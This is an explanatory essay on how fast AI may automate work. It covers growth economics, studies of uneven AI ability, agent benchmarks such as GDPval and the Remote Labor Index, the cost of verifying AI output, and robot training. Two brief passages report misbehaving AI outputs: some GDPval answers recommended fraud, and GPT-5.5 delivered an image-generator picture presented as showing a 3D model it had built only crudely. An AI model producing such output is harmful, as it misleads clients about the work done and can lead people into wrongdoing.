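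*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is fair, because an exponential process also looks gradual at the beginning. The dispute would be easier to settle if Narayanan and Kapoor said what they expect by 2035 or 2045, but they decline because they think such scenarios make sense only to people who already expect superintelligence. They were more specific about the near term in September 2025, when they expected 2027 to look much like 2025.

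Narayanan and Kapoor also limit the argument to economic effects. They note that someone who wants to use AI for a cyberattack does not have to wait for an organisation to adopt it.

### Ordinary jobs first, then very fast growth

In Epoch AI's newsletter, Erdil and Barnett start with the sources of growth. American output per hour of work rose by about 1.9 percent a year between 1988 and 2022. They cite an official estimate that privately funded research and development (R&D) contributed about 0.2 percentage points of that. They add roughly the same for public research, which brings the contribution of all research to about a fifth of the growth. Around half came from capital deepening, which means giving each worker more equipment and buildings. Better management, the spread of known methods and learning by doing account for much of the rest.

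Companies that want to earn money from AI should aim it at ordinary work rather than research. The United States spends about 20 times as much on other labour as on research labour. Erdil and Barnett also estimate that a 1 percent increase in labour raises output by about 0.6 percent, around five times the effect of a 1 percent increase in R&D.

These figures probably understate how much research contributes to output. Growth accounting credits the gains from a new machine to capital even when someone first had to invent it, and a discovery often benefits firms that did not pay for it. Erdil and Barnett also consider a more generous assumption, that research explains all the productivity growth not explained by labour and capital. A 1 percent increase in R&D would then raise output by about 0.3 percent, still only half the effect of labour. But neither estimate comes from an economy in which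 AI could increase research a thousandfold.

They doubt that such an increase would achieve much by itself, because AI experiments need chips. Of the software fields they examined, AI had the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that the two tend to rise together, though it doesn't show how far one could advance without the other. If research runs short of chips, AI can help only by working in chip factories and the industries that supply them.

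So AI would spread through the economy as it learned more tasks, mainly because companies kept adding computing power. Each wave of automation would be visible and disruptive long before growth exploded. The effect on output would be small at first. Erdil and Barnett's figure of 0.6 implies that agents doing the equivalent of an extra 10 percent of the country's labour would raise output by about 6 percent, perhaps over several years. If AI doubled the effective workforce but buildings and equipment stayed the same, output would rise by about 52 percent.

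Growth works differently once machines can do nearly any job, because investment can then buy workers as well as equipment, as in Binder's industrial explosion. Firms also learn as they produce, so doubling workers and equipment should more than double output. If, for illustration, it raised output 2.2-fold and the economy reinvested a constant share, each doubling would take about 9 percent less time than the one before. Erdil and Barnett think growth could eventually reach ten times today's rate or more. That would require robots too, because agents on a computer cannot build more equipment.

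The slow beginning could last a long time. Erdil told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that automating everything a remote worker can do might take about 30 years. In a conversation about their forecasts, Erdil's median estimate for when American economic growth would exceed 5 percent a year was 30 to 35 years away, while Barnett's was 10 to 15. Their shared argument is about the order of events and doesn't settle the dates.

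The idea that automation will reach ordinary jobs before research is already open to some doubt. By Anthropic's own count, Claude leads about a quarter of the company's AI research, and probably few ordinary offices have handed over as much of their work to AI. But people still supervise that research, and in August Narayanan and Kapoor published early evidence from two case studies that agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research.

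The history of the horse shows how both views could be right for a time. Roots of Progress quotes the American agricultural census of 1860, which reported an "extraordinary increase in the number of horses" as the railways spread. Trains carried goods between towns, and horses carried them the last few miles until engines became small enough for trucks and tractors. Narayanan expects people to keep a similar role alongside AI, deciding what it should do and checking the results, like a crane operator whose machine does the lifting. Erdil and Barnett expect AI to learn that work too.

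Narayanan says a future in which AI owns and runs companies would be dystopian even if the AI did what its makers intended, and that keeping people in control will take policy and politics. The forecast of slow change is therefore partly a recommendation, and a country that allowed AI to run companies could end up much closer to the economy Erdil and Barnett describe.

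## Whether AI improves in jumps on a few tasks or steadily across many

Erdil and Barnett expect AI to spread through the economy as it learns more tasks. How much warning workers get depends partly on how AI learns those tasks. If each new model suddenly masters a few tasks, the people who do them may have only months to adapt. If models instead get slightly better at almost everything each year, more people will feel the effects, but they will have more warning.

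### The consultants' experiment

The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 study by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues. They randomly divided 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group into three groups. One worked without AI, another used GPT-4, and the third used GPT-4 after a short introduction to writing prompts.

One assignment was to develop a new product and plan its launch. The consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2 percent more of the subtasks, worked about 25 percent faster and produced work that graders rated about 32 percent higher, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026). Those who scored in the bottom half of an initial test improved by 31 percent, compared with 11 percent for those in the top half.

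The other assignment was a brand strategy case that required consultants to combine spreadsheet data with hints in interview notes. Without AI, 84.5 percent reached the right answer. With GPT-4, 70.6 percent did, and only 60 percent did among those who had also had the introduction to prompting. GPT-4 had processed the numbers correctly but missed a crucial point in the interviews, and many consultants trusted it. The introduction may have made them more confident in the tool without helping them spot its mistakes.

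The jagged frontier is the boundary between tasks AI does well and tasks it does badly. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its 2023 frontier is mostly of historical interest. The experiment also tested people working with AI, whereas automation needs AI that can do the task alone. The more lasting result is that experienced professionals often couldn't tell when the AI was wrong. This result comes from a single brand strategy case, so it shows that hard-to-spot errors exist but not how common they are.

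### Six thousand tasks

The MIT FutureTech study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), covers far more kinds of work. It describes two ways AI could improve. In a crashing wave, models nearly always succeed at tasks up to a certain length and nearly always fail at longer ones, so a small improvement turns failure into success on tasks near that length. In a rising tide, the success rate falls only slowly as tasks get longer, and each new model does somewhat better at tasks of every length.

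The researchers started with the 18,786 tasks in O*NET and used GPT-4 to pick out 11,768 on which a language model might cut a worker's time by at least 10 percent. They then used GPT-5 to turn each task into specific assignments of about 150 words that included all the necessary information. The July 2026 results cover 6,648 of the tasks.

Five models, drawn from a pool of 41 released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered each assignment in up to 700 words. The graders came from Prolific, an online survey platform, and had at least six months' experience in the occupation. The researchers didn't tell them that AI had written the answers. The graders estimated how long the assignment would take a person and rated each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see it. A 7 meant the answer was minimally sufficient without edits, an 8 meant it was as good as an average worker's,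 and a 9 meant it was better. The researchers replaced about 43 percent of the data they first collected because of problems such as repetitive ratings or implausible time estimates.

That left 60,845 ratings. About 60 percent were 7 or higher, 50 percent were 8 or higher, and 27 percent were 9.

To tell a wave from a tide, the researchers fitted this equation to the ratings:

log-odds of success = α + β · log₁₀(task length)

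The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a success rate of 60 percent means odds of 1.5. The slope, β, measures how much worse AI does on longer tasks. A steep negative slope indicates a crashing wave, and a slope near zero indicates a rising tide.

Mertens and colleagues found a slope of −0.27, which means the success rate drops by six or seven percentage points when a task is ten times as long. In METR's data on software and research tasks, they found a slope of −1.08, which would lower a success rate of 60 percent to 34 percent for the same increase in length.

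A second version of the equation adds each model's release date. The table's success rates for the best models of each period are calculated with this version.

| Time the task takes a person | Spring 2024 | Summer 2025 | January 2030, if the trend holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 69% | 79% | 96% |
| 1.5 hours | 60% | 71% | 94% |
| 8 hours | 54% | 67% | 92% |
| 24 hours | 51% | 63% | 91% |

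Mertens and colleagues project that in 2030 AI will do most of these tasks at a minimally sufficient level 88 to 97 percent of the time, and at the quality of an average worker 85 to 96 percent of the time. They treat these figures as upper bounds because growth in computing power may slow.

The odds of success rose by about half each year. At that pace, the success rate on a task would take nearly 11 years to rise from 10 percent to 90 percent. If success rates fell as steeply with task length as they do in METR's data, and the length of task that AI could do at a given success rate doubled just as quickly, the same rise would take about three years.

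The study puts that doubling time at 2.7 months, which suggests much faster progress than the table does. The doubling time is so short because success rates fall only slightly as tasks get longer. When AI does almost as well on an eight-hour task as on a one-hour task, a small improvement is enough to raise its success rate on the longer task to its old rate on the shorter one. The researchers therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

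Newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks. Larger models did better than smaller ones mainly on short tasks. In half of the 22 groups of occupations, task length had no statistically clear effect.

### Whether the curve is really that flat

METR's very short tasks, some of which take a person only seconds, don't seem to fully explain its steeper slope, which was still −0.99 when Mertens and colleagues removed the shortest ones. Errors in the graders' time estimates would make the curve look flatter than it is, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference in slope.

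The more likely explanation is that METR's tasks usually have a definite right answer. One bug can make a program fail, while a report with one weak paragraph may still be acceptable. The subject of the tasks matters less, since computing and mathematics occupations in the MIT study had a slope of only −0.29.

How the researchers wrote the assignments may also have flattened the curve. Much of what makes a task long for a person is finding the right files, asking colleagues and waiting for replies, but the models had all the information from the start. They never had to open a document, use other software or revise their work after a conversation. The 700-word limit could have made long tasks harder, by leaving less room for a complete answer, or easier, by giving graders less to find fault with.

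Thinking Aides' *Rising Tides*, a blog post drafted with the help of chatbots, criticises an earlier version of the study. It suggests that graders may have been tired or generous when they judged long tasks, and that people on Prolific probably guessed that AI had written the answers. Such guesses would affect the overall success rate more than the slope. Generous grading is a bigger concern, because it is hard to judge a week's work from a page and a half of text.

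Another objection in the post is that a "minimally sufficient" legal brief is of little use if a lawyer has to check all of it. Raising the standard to an average worker's quality lowers the success rate by ten percentage points but hardly changes the slope, so the objection applies mainly to the headline numbers.

### Why similar tasks get different results

Models do better on tasks that resemble many of the examples they learned from. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) represents what an AI knows as points scattered at random along a line of tasks. The AI answers correctly at those points and has to estimate the answers between them. Its expected error is largest in the middle of a wide gap.

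Gans compares this to a bridge whose planks sag more when the supports are further apart. Suppose the gaps between supports alternate in length, two metres and then eight. The average gap is five metres, but the long gaps make up 80 percent of the bridge's length. Averaged over the distance walked, the gap is therefore 6.8 metres (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8). A person who considers anything above six metres unsafe should refuse to cross, even though the average gap looks safe. If the supports are placed at random, a randomly chosen spot on the bridge lies in a gap that is, on average, twice as long as the average gap.

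Doubling the number of supports would shorten the gaps to one metre and four. The bridge would be much safer, but the long spans would still make up 80 percent of its length. AI could likewise get steadily better while remaining just as uneven. Spacing the original supports evenly, five metres apart, would also make the bridge safe enough for the cautious person. AI companies may be able to do something similar by looking for weak spots and training models on them, whereas new knowledge in Gans's basic model arrives at random. His model explains how steady progress and surprising failures can coexist, but it doesn't measure either.

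*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* likewise argues that unevenness depends on a model's training goals and data as well as its size. The 2026 paper does not test this theory on real training runs, leaving that to later work.

Automatic checking makes training more uneven across tasks. Computers can cheaply check answers in programming and mathematics, so models get more useful practice at these than at writing a brand strategy, which no computer can reliably mark.

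AI also fails because it lacks context and memory. A consultant who has worked with a client for a year knows which figures the finance department distrusts and why the last campaign failed. An AI has only its training and whatever information someone gives it. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect this limit to fade as models look up current information and keep learning from their work. The MIT study largely removed the problem by supplying the context, so AI's performance in real offices is probably more uneven than the study's results suggest.

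### The cost of checking

A firm may automate one task and leave another to people, even if AI is equally good at both, because the AI's work takes longer to check on one than on the other. Suppose each task takes an employee an hour, and AI gets each right 70 percent of the time. The employee checks the AI's work and redoes it when it is wrong, so redoing adds an average of 18 minutes per task. The firm then needs 23 minutes of labour per task if checking takes five minutes, but 68 if checking takes 50, which is more than the hour it would need without AI.

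Catalini and colleagues build a theory of automation around this difference. The cost of having AI do a task falls as computing gets cheaper. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly, because it depends on people's time and experience. They argue that this is why chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code caught on first, since a person can judge the output in seconds. They divide work into four zones:

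| | People can afford to check it | People cannot afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Hard to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

Bookkeeping that has to match a bank statement would probably belong in the first zone. A long financial analysis whose mistakes take years to appear could belong in the Runaway Risk Zone, where Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push firms into using AI without proper checks, raising output while hidden errors build up. They also warn that automating junior work would leave fewer experts able to check AI later, because people gain that expertise by doing routine work.

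Anthropic's experience fits part of this theory, since Claude writes most of the company's code and human review now limits how fast the work proceeds. But the prediction that the gap will keep widening assumes that checking stays expensive, and software already does some of the checking in programming and mathematics. Catalini and colleagues reply that using AI to check AI can create false confidence, because both may have the same blind spots. This is a serious problem when only another language model can judge the work, but less so when a calculation or physical test can check it.

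### A job with ten tasks

Steady progress in AI can still end a job suddenly. Suppose a job has ten tasks, and the employer will let AI do a task alone once it succeeds 90 percent of the time. The employer can do without the employee only when AI reaches that rate on all ten.

In the first job, AI starts with similar success rates on every task, from 55 to 65 percent. In the second, the rates vary widely, at 90, 85, 80, 70, 65, 60, 50, 45, 35 and 20 percent. The average is 60 percent in both. Suppose the odds of success on every task rise by half each year, roughly the pace in the MIT study.

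| Tasks that have passed | Start | 2 years | 4 years | 5 years | 6 years | 8 years | 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even job | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Uneven job | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

For almost four years, AI can't do any of the tasks in the even job well enough to take them over. Within about another year, it can do all of them. The worker in the uneven job loses tasks one at a time and is still needed for almost nine years. A rising tide could therefore cause more abrupt job losses than jagged progress, because tasks that start at the same level reach the employer's threshold at nearly the same time. The worker in the even job could still foresee the loss by tracking AI's success rates, but not by counting the tasks it had taken over.

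A 90 percent threshold for each task may also be too low. If mistakes are independent and the job fails whenever any task does, AI that is right 90 percent of the time on each of ten tasks gets the whole job right only 35 percent of the time. To get the whole job right 90 percent of the time, it would need a success rate of about 99 percent on each task. Reaching that rate at the same pace would take almost six more years.

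Economists call this O-ring production, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In *O-Ring Automation*, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb apply the idea to partly automated jobs. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker has more time for the rest and can do them better. For example, if concentrating on five tasks raises her success rate on each from 90 to 95 percent, her chance of getting all five right rises from 59 to 77 percent.

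A machine that matched her old 90 percent would now be worse than she is at every remaining task. Using it for only one of them would lower quality, and the firm would still have to pay her, but using it for all five might be worthwhile because the firm would save her whole wage. Firms may therefore automate several tasks at once even if the machines improve smoothly, though the worker may become more valuable for a while first.

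Few jobs consist entirely of tasks that a language model could take over, so in most jobs, AI that works only on a computer could do much of the work but not all of it.

### Smooth averages and sudden changes

The ten-task example assumes that AI gets steadily better at each task. The MIT study doesn't establish this, because its curves average over thousands of tasks. Suppose AI mastered each of 100 tasks overnight, on dates spread evenly over ten years. The average success rate would rise smoothly by ten percentage points a year, even though each task changed suddenly for the people doing it. If the dates were unrelated to task length, the curve of success rate against task length would also be flat.

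To find out whether AI improves on individual tasks in jumps or steadily, researchers would have to give successive models the same assignments many times. The MIT study usually had one grader rate five different models on each assignment, which gives too few ratings to show how performance on any single task changed.

The evidence therefore supports jaggedness in the sense that AI's abilities are uneven across tasks at any one moment. GPT-4 helped people with one consulting assignment and misled them on another, and success rates in the MIT study differed by almost 20 percentage points between legal work and repair work. There is little evidence that AI hits a sharp limit on task length in ordinary office writing, or that large groups of such tasks will go from impossible to easy within a year. METR's steeper curve makes rapid change more plausible in software and research, where it would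 matter most for an intelligence explosion.

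## How much knowledge work AI agents can do from start to finish

The MIT study tested AI on short written answers, but people who pay for work done on a computer often want more, such as a working program or a set of drawings based on a folder of photographs and measurements. Several tests measure how often AI agents can deliver such work without help. The best scores range from about 16 percent on one test to 85 percent on another, largely because the tests involve different kinds of work.

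### Freelance projects

The lowest scores come from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 240 projects that professionals, mostly freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, had already completed. Each project comes with a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. One project is a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a recorded voice-over. Another is a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects are much larger.

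Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether the AI's work is at least as good and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The evaluators agreed with one another 94 percent of the time, but high agreement is easier to reach when nearly every project fails. They spent about 11 minutes on each judgement, so they may have missed subtle faults.

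In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5 percent of the projects, but these were worth only 1.2 percent of the total value. Across all the agents, nearly half of the deliverables were of poor quality and over a third were incomplete. Some agents delivered eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes. The few successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and interactive charts.

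Anthropic's Fable 5 has the highest result so far, 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, tested at about the same time, reached 8.3 and 6.3 percent. The leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* does not include later models, such as GPT-6 Astra. With only 240 projects, chance could move Fable 5's score by four or five percentage points either way.

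Better models explain only part of the rise. The first agents could spend up to $30 on a project, while the newer ones could spend $50, or $150 for Fable 5. The newer agents had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent criticised each piece of work until it approved the work or the money ran out. Even so, the Center for AI Safety says that none of the three Fable 5 projects it displays would pass as finished work.

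### Professional documents and desktop work

Agents do much better on *GDPval*, a test from OpenAI (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The tasks cover 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Most require a single file, such as a report, spreadsheet or slide deck. The median task among the 220 that OpenAI has made public takes a professional five hours.

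An expert from the same occupation judges which is better, the professional's work or the model's, without knowing which is which. Each comparison takes over an hour. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score in the first round, winning or tying 47.6 percent of the time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9 percent for GPT-5.5.

That does not mean 15 percent of the model's work is useless, or that the rest is safe to use without checking. Two experts judging the same pair of outputs agree only 71 percent of the time. When OpenAI asked other experts to review tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged the model's work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. They preferred the model's work in 23 percent of the ratings and rated it bad or worse in about 29 percent, including roughly 3 percent in which it would have been catastrophic in real use, for example because the model gave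 a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud.

Newer models are not always better at these tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, runs its own version of GDPval and found that GPT-6 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra averaged 24 turns per task and Sol averaged 45, so Astra may have stopped too soon. On a later version of the test, Artificial Analysis ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first, but models from Meta and Kimi are so close behind that the order could be due to chance. AI judges rank the models against one another, so these ratings don't show how often a model would match a professional.

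OSWorld 2.0 tests whether an agent can operate a computer as an office worker does, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. It has 108 desktop workflows, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. According to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), an agent needs more than 250 steps on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the first version, and most tasks require it to carry information between at least two applications or services. The browser tasks use 31 websites that the researchers host themselves. If a task calls for information or permission from the user, a simulated user provides it.

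Strategic Revenue reports OpenAI's own figures of 72.6 percent for Astra and 65.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also finished in about 47 percent less time. These figures call for caution because software scores the results and can do so in two ways. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) gives both a binary score, which counts only completed tasks, and a partial score, which credits partial progress.

An agent's score can depend heavily on whether a test gives partial credit. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, another test of professional work, Gemini 4 Carbon completes 45.9 percent of the tasks but scores 77.4 percent with partial credit. The lower number is more useful to an employer who wants a finished job.

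### Why the scores are so far apart

| Test | What the agent has to do | Median human time | Who or what grades it | Earlier result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Complete a freelance project | 11.5 hours | People | 2.5% (Manus) | 15.8% (Fable 5) |
| GDPval | Produce a professional document or similar file | 5 hours | Experts in the occupation | 47.6% (Opus 4.1) | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) |
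| OSWorld 2.0 | Finish a workflow on a desktop computer | 1.6 hours | Software | 65.7% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 72.6% (Astra) |
| METR's time horizon | Solve a task, usually in software | Seconds to many hours | Software | 4 minutes (GPT-4) | At least 16 hours (Mythos Preview) |

The first two tests compare AI with a paid professional, yet the best scores differ by a factor of five. Project length does not seem to be the main reason. On GDPval, models do worse on longer tasks, but on the Remote Labor Index their success rates stay level or rise slightly as projects get longer. Agents still can't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled musician can do quickly, but they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

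The more likely reason is that GDPval's tasks usually end in a document, which language models are good at producing, while many of the freelance projects involve animation, architecture or 3D design. For those, the agent has to operate specialised software and judge how the result looks. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the redesigned bathroom, but it had used an image generator, and the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen.

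The choice of projects may make agents look worse at virtual labour overall than they are. Mazeika and colleagues left out back-end programming, for example, because evaluators could not easily judge it on their web platform, and programming is one of the things agents do best.

Other omissions make agents look better. Neither test includes a client who changes her mind halfway through, or a colleague who has to agree to the plan. When OpenAI shortened the GDPval instructions to 42 percent of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on such tests to correlate with real usefulness. But they think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

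### How to read a time horizon

METR's measure is a length of time instead of a percentage. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, first timed skilled people on a set of tasks, then had AI agents attempt the same tasks. For each model, they fitted the same kind of curve as the MIT study did. The latest set has 228 tasks, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). The curve can be written as

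log-odds of success = β · log₂(h / t)

where t is the human time for the task and β is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the log-odds are zero and the success rate is 50 percent, so h is the 50 percent time horizon.

Suppose a model has a 50 percent horizon of eight hours, meaning it succeeds on half of eight-hour tasks, and its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. It succeeds on a third of 16-hour tasks and two-thirds of four-hour tasks. An 80 percent success rate means odds of four to one, so the task length must be halved twice, to two hours. The 90 percent horizon is about 53 minutes, and the 99 percent horizon is about five minutes. The 80 percent horizon is much shorter than the 50 percent horizon because success falls gradually as tasks get longer, and the model already fails at some tasks far shorter than eight hours.

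*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can work unattended for eight hours. The agent might finish an eight-hour task in 20 minutes, or run all night and fail.

GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes. Kwa and colleagues put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. The highest value METR has published is "at least 16 hours", for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable because few of its current tasks are that long. When a model passes most of the longest tasks, METR can only estimate where its success rate would fall to half by extending the curve beyond the data, and a few lucky or unlucky attempts can move that estimate by many hours.

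Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, though a correction in March later lowered some recent values by up to 20 percent. Going from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes about 3.4 doublings, which would take ten months at the faster pace and two years at the slower one.

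Such dates apply to tasks like METR's. A computer could mark every task in METR's original set, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that training by trial and error works best on tasks of this kind. The time people need for METR's tasks is a fairly good guide to how hard they are for AI, though *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* finds that the relationship bends between two and 30 minutes. On the Remote Labor Index, longer projects are no harder for agents, so the Center for AI Safety does not calculate a horizon. We therefore can't use a doubling time from software to predict when AI will be able to do an animator's or an architect's work. A doubling time can also exaggerate progress, as it did in the MIT study, where success rates rose only gradually.

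### How small errors add up

Mistakes build up over the steps of a task, as they do over the tasks in a job. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, its chance of getting 100 steps in a row right is only about 37 percent (0.99¹⁰⁰).

| Success on each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 250 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 8% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 78% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 98% |

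An increase in an agent's success rate per step from 99 to 99.9 percent would be hard to notice on a single step, but it would make a 100-step task more likely to succeed than fail.

The same arithmetic suggests that an agent's success rate might have a half-life, as a radioactive substance does. If the risk of a fatal error is the same for every minute a task would take a human, an agent that completes half of eight-hour tasks would complete a quarter of 16-hour ones. It would complete 80 percent of tasks that take about 2.6 hours and 99 percent of those that take about seven minutes. METR's type of curve gives similar figures in the example above.

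Both calculations assume that no mistake can be undone. In practice, an agent can undo some mistakes, such as opening the wrong file. Suppose it makes an error on 1 percent of its steps, but a check catches nine out of ten errors and lets it redo the step. Only about one step in 1,000 is then left with an error, and the agent's chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 percent. Kwa and colleagues think much of the growth in time horizons comes from greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

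OpenAI got a smaller gain on GDPval by telling GPT-5 to turn its documents into images and inspect them before submitting them. The agent did so in 97 percent of runs, up from 15 percent, and the share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors fell from 86 to 64 percent. Together with other changes, including choosing the best of four attempts, the instruction raised the model's win rate by five percentage points.

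An AI that checks another AI's work may miss the same mistakes. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it until its pass rate for older models matched that of human evaluators. The judge then passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators had passed 6.3 percent. To catch the fake bathroom picture, for example, the judge would have had to open the file and look at the 3D model.

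### A rewritten program and two rejected papers

The rewrite of Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript, shows how much AI agents can do when their work is easy to check. Bun's developers wrote it mainly in the programming language Zig, and agents directed by one engineer rewrote it in another language, Rust, in 11 days. A rewrite this large would normally take a team much longer.

But a port is an unusually well-defined job. The new program has to do what the old one does, so nobody has to decide what to build. If the agents are unsure how a feature should behave, they can read or run the original code, and they can use existing tests to check whether the new version matches. One engineer still directed the work, so it was not fully autonomous. A famous success is also little evidence of how often similar attempts fail.

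In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 questions from unpublished AI research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two cases can't establish a success rate, and researchers may prefer their own way of answering a question. Still, the agents probably found programming easier than deciding which experiments would answer the question and whether the results did so. For those decisions, they had no existing answer to copy and no automatic test to show when they were wrong.

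### What a finished task costs

An attempt by an AI costs very little, but an attempt is not a finished task. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that an average GDPval task takes a professional 404 minutes and costs $361 in wages. GPT-5's attempt costs 474 times less, or about 76 cents. Someone then has to review it, which takes 109 minutes and costs $86, and redo the task if the work isn't good enough. The expected cost is

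cost of the attempt + cost of review + chance of failure × cost of human work

GPT-5's work beat the professional's 39 percent of the time in this analysis, so the total is $0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361, or about $307. Having the professional do the task from the start costs only 1.18 times as much. Letting the model try repeatedly before giving up raises that ratio to 1.63. GPT-4o costs seven cents an attempt but wins only 12.5 percent of the time, so using it once and then fixing the result costs more than not using AI.

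By the same formula, the task would be about 2.6 times cheaper with GPT-5.5, which wins or ties 84.9 percent of the time, if the attempt and the review cost the same as before. A free model that never failed would make it only 4.2 times cheaper if human review still cost $86. These figures leave out the cost of a catastrophic mistake that the reviewer misses. They also understate AI's savings by leaving out the review that a professional's own work would often need.

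On freelance projects, agents may not be cheaper yet. If Fable 5 spent its full $150 limit on every project and succeeded on 15.8 percent of them, each success would cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 for the professionals. The real figure is lower because most projects cost less than the limit, but it excludes the cost of reviewing about six deliverables to find one that is good enough. A client who gave the agent only the kinds of project it does well would pay much less.

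Whether the price is still falling depends on how it is measured. Artificial Analysis finds that Astra matches the overall score of Claude Fable 5.1 at $3.26 a task instead of $7.63, so the price of that level of ability fell by more than half. But Astra costs about 60 percent more per task than GPT-5.6 Sol, which scores six points lower. On coding tasks, Astra costs $7.09, about 15 percent more than Sol. Similarly, an attempt at a GDPval task became about 11 times more expensive between GPT-4o and GPT-5, while the expected cost of a finished task fell from about $400 to $307.

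Work that an older model could already do is therefore getting cheaper, while an attempt by the newest model often costs more than before. For an employer, the higher price is worth paying only if the newest model finishes tasks that older ones failed, or is reliable enough that its work needs less review. On GDPval, an expert's review takes an hour and three-quarters and costs over 100 times as much as GPT-5's attempt, so shortening the review would save far more than making the model cheaper.

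## What robots can do reliably outside a demonstration

A firm can delete a spreadsheet that an AI agent got wrong and start again, but a robot's mistake may break a part or stop a production line. The firm therefore needs to know how often a robot fails before leaving it unsupervised. A video shows only that a robot did a task once. Success rates, speed and the amount of human help are better guides to whether it could do the job all day. McCluskey's 2030 forecast for general-purpose robots depends on this kind of evidence.

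### How robots learn

Most AI-controlled robots start by learning through imitation. In teleoperation, a person steers the robot's arms through a task while the robot records its camera images and joint movements. Engineers use many of these recordings to train a vision-language-action model, which turns images and a written instruction into motion.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of this kind from the start-up Physical Intelligence. The model has about five billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Most belong to a part that had already been trained on images and text. A smaller network of 860 million parameters produces the movements, and most of the robots carry out 50 of its commands a second.

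Good demonstrations are expensive, so Ai and colleagues also trained a model on failed attempts, recordings of earlier models and videos of people. To stop the model from copying the bad examples, they labelled recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. Operators can then request fast, high-quality motion when they instruct the robot. In a test on folding T-shirts and shorts, the model trained with labels kept improving as the researchers added poorer recordings, while a model trained without labels could get worse.

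Generalist, another start-up, trained the base of its GEN-1 model without any robot data. It used half a million hours of recordings, mostly from people wearing cheap devices as they worked. It then trains the model on about an hour of robot data for each new task.

A simulated robot can practise millions of times without breaking anything, but simulators reproduce friction, cloth and dirt poorly. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*, an industry analyst's account of humanoid robots in Chinese factories, says a model trained only in simulation scores 30 to 60. Real data from training grounds raises the score to about 80, and only data from the production line, with its oil stains and changing light, brings the success rate above 98 percent. The article doesn't explain how these scores were measured.

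AI can also generate artificial training data. NVIDIA used such data to train its GR00T N1.5 model, which could then perform some kinds of action that nobody had demonstrated by teleoperation. On unfamiliar objects, it succeeded 15 percent of the time, and 55 percent after further training that included videos of people handling those objects.

In reinforcement learning, the robot improves through its own attempts. *π*0.6* (2025), an earlier paper from Physical Intelligence, describes the process:

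1. The robot learns from demonstrations until it can do the task some of the time.
2. It practises, while a person sometimes takes over to correct it. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success.
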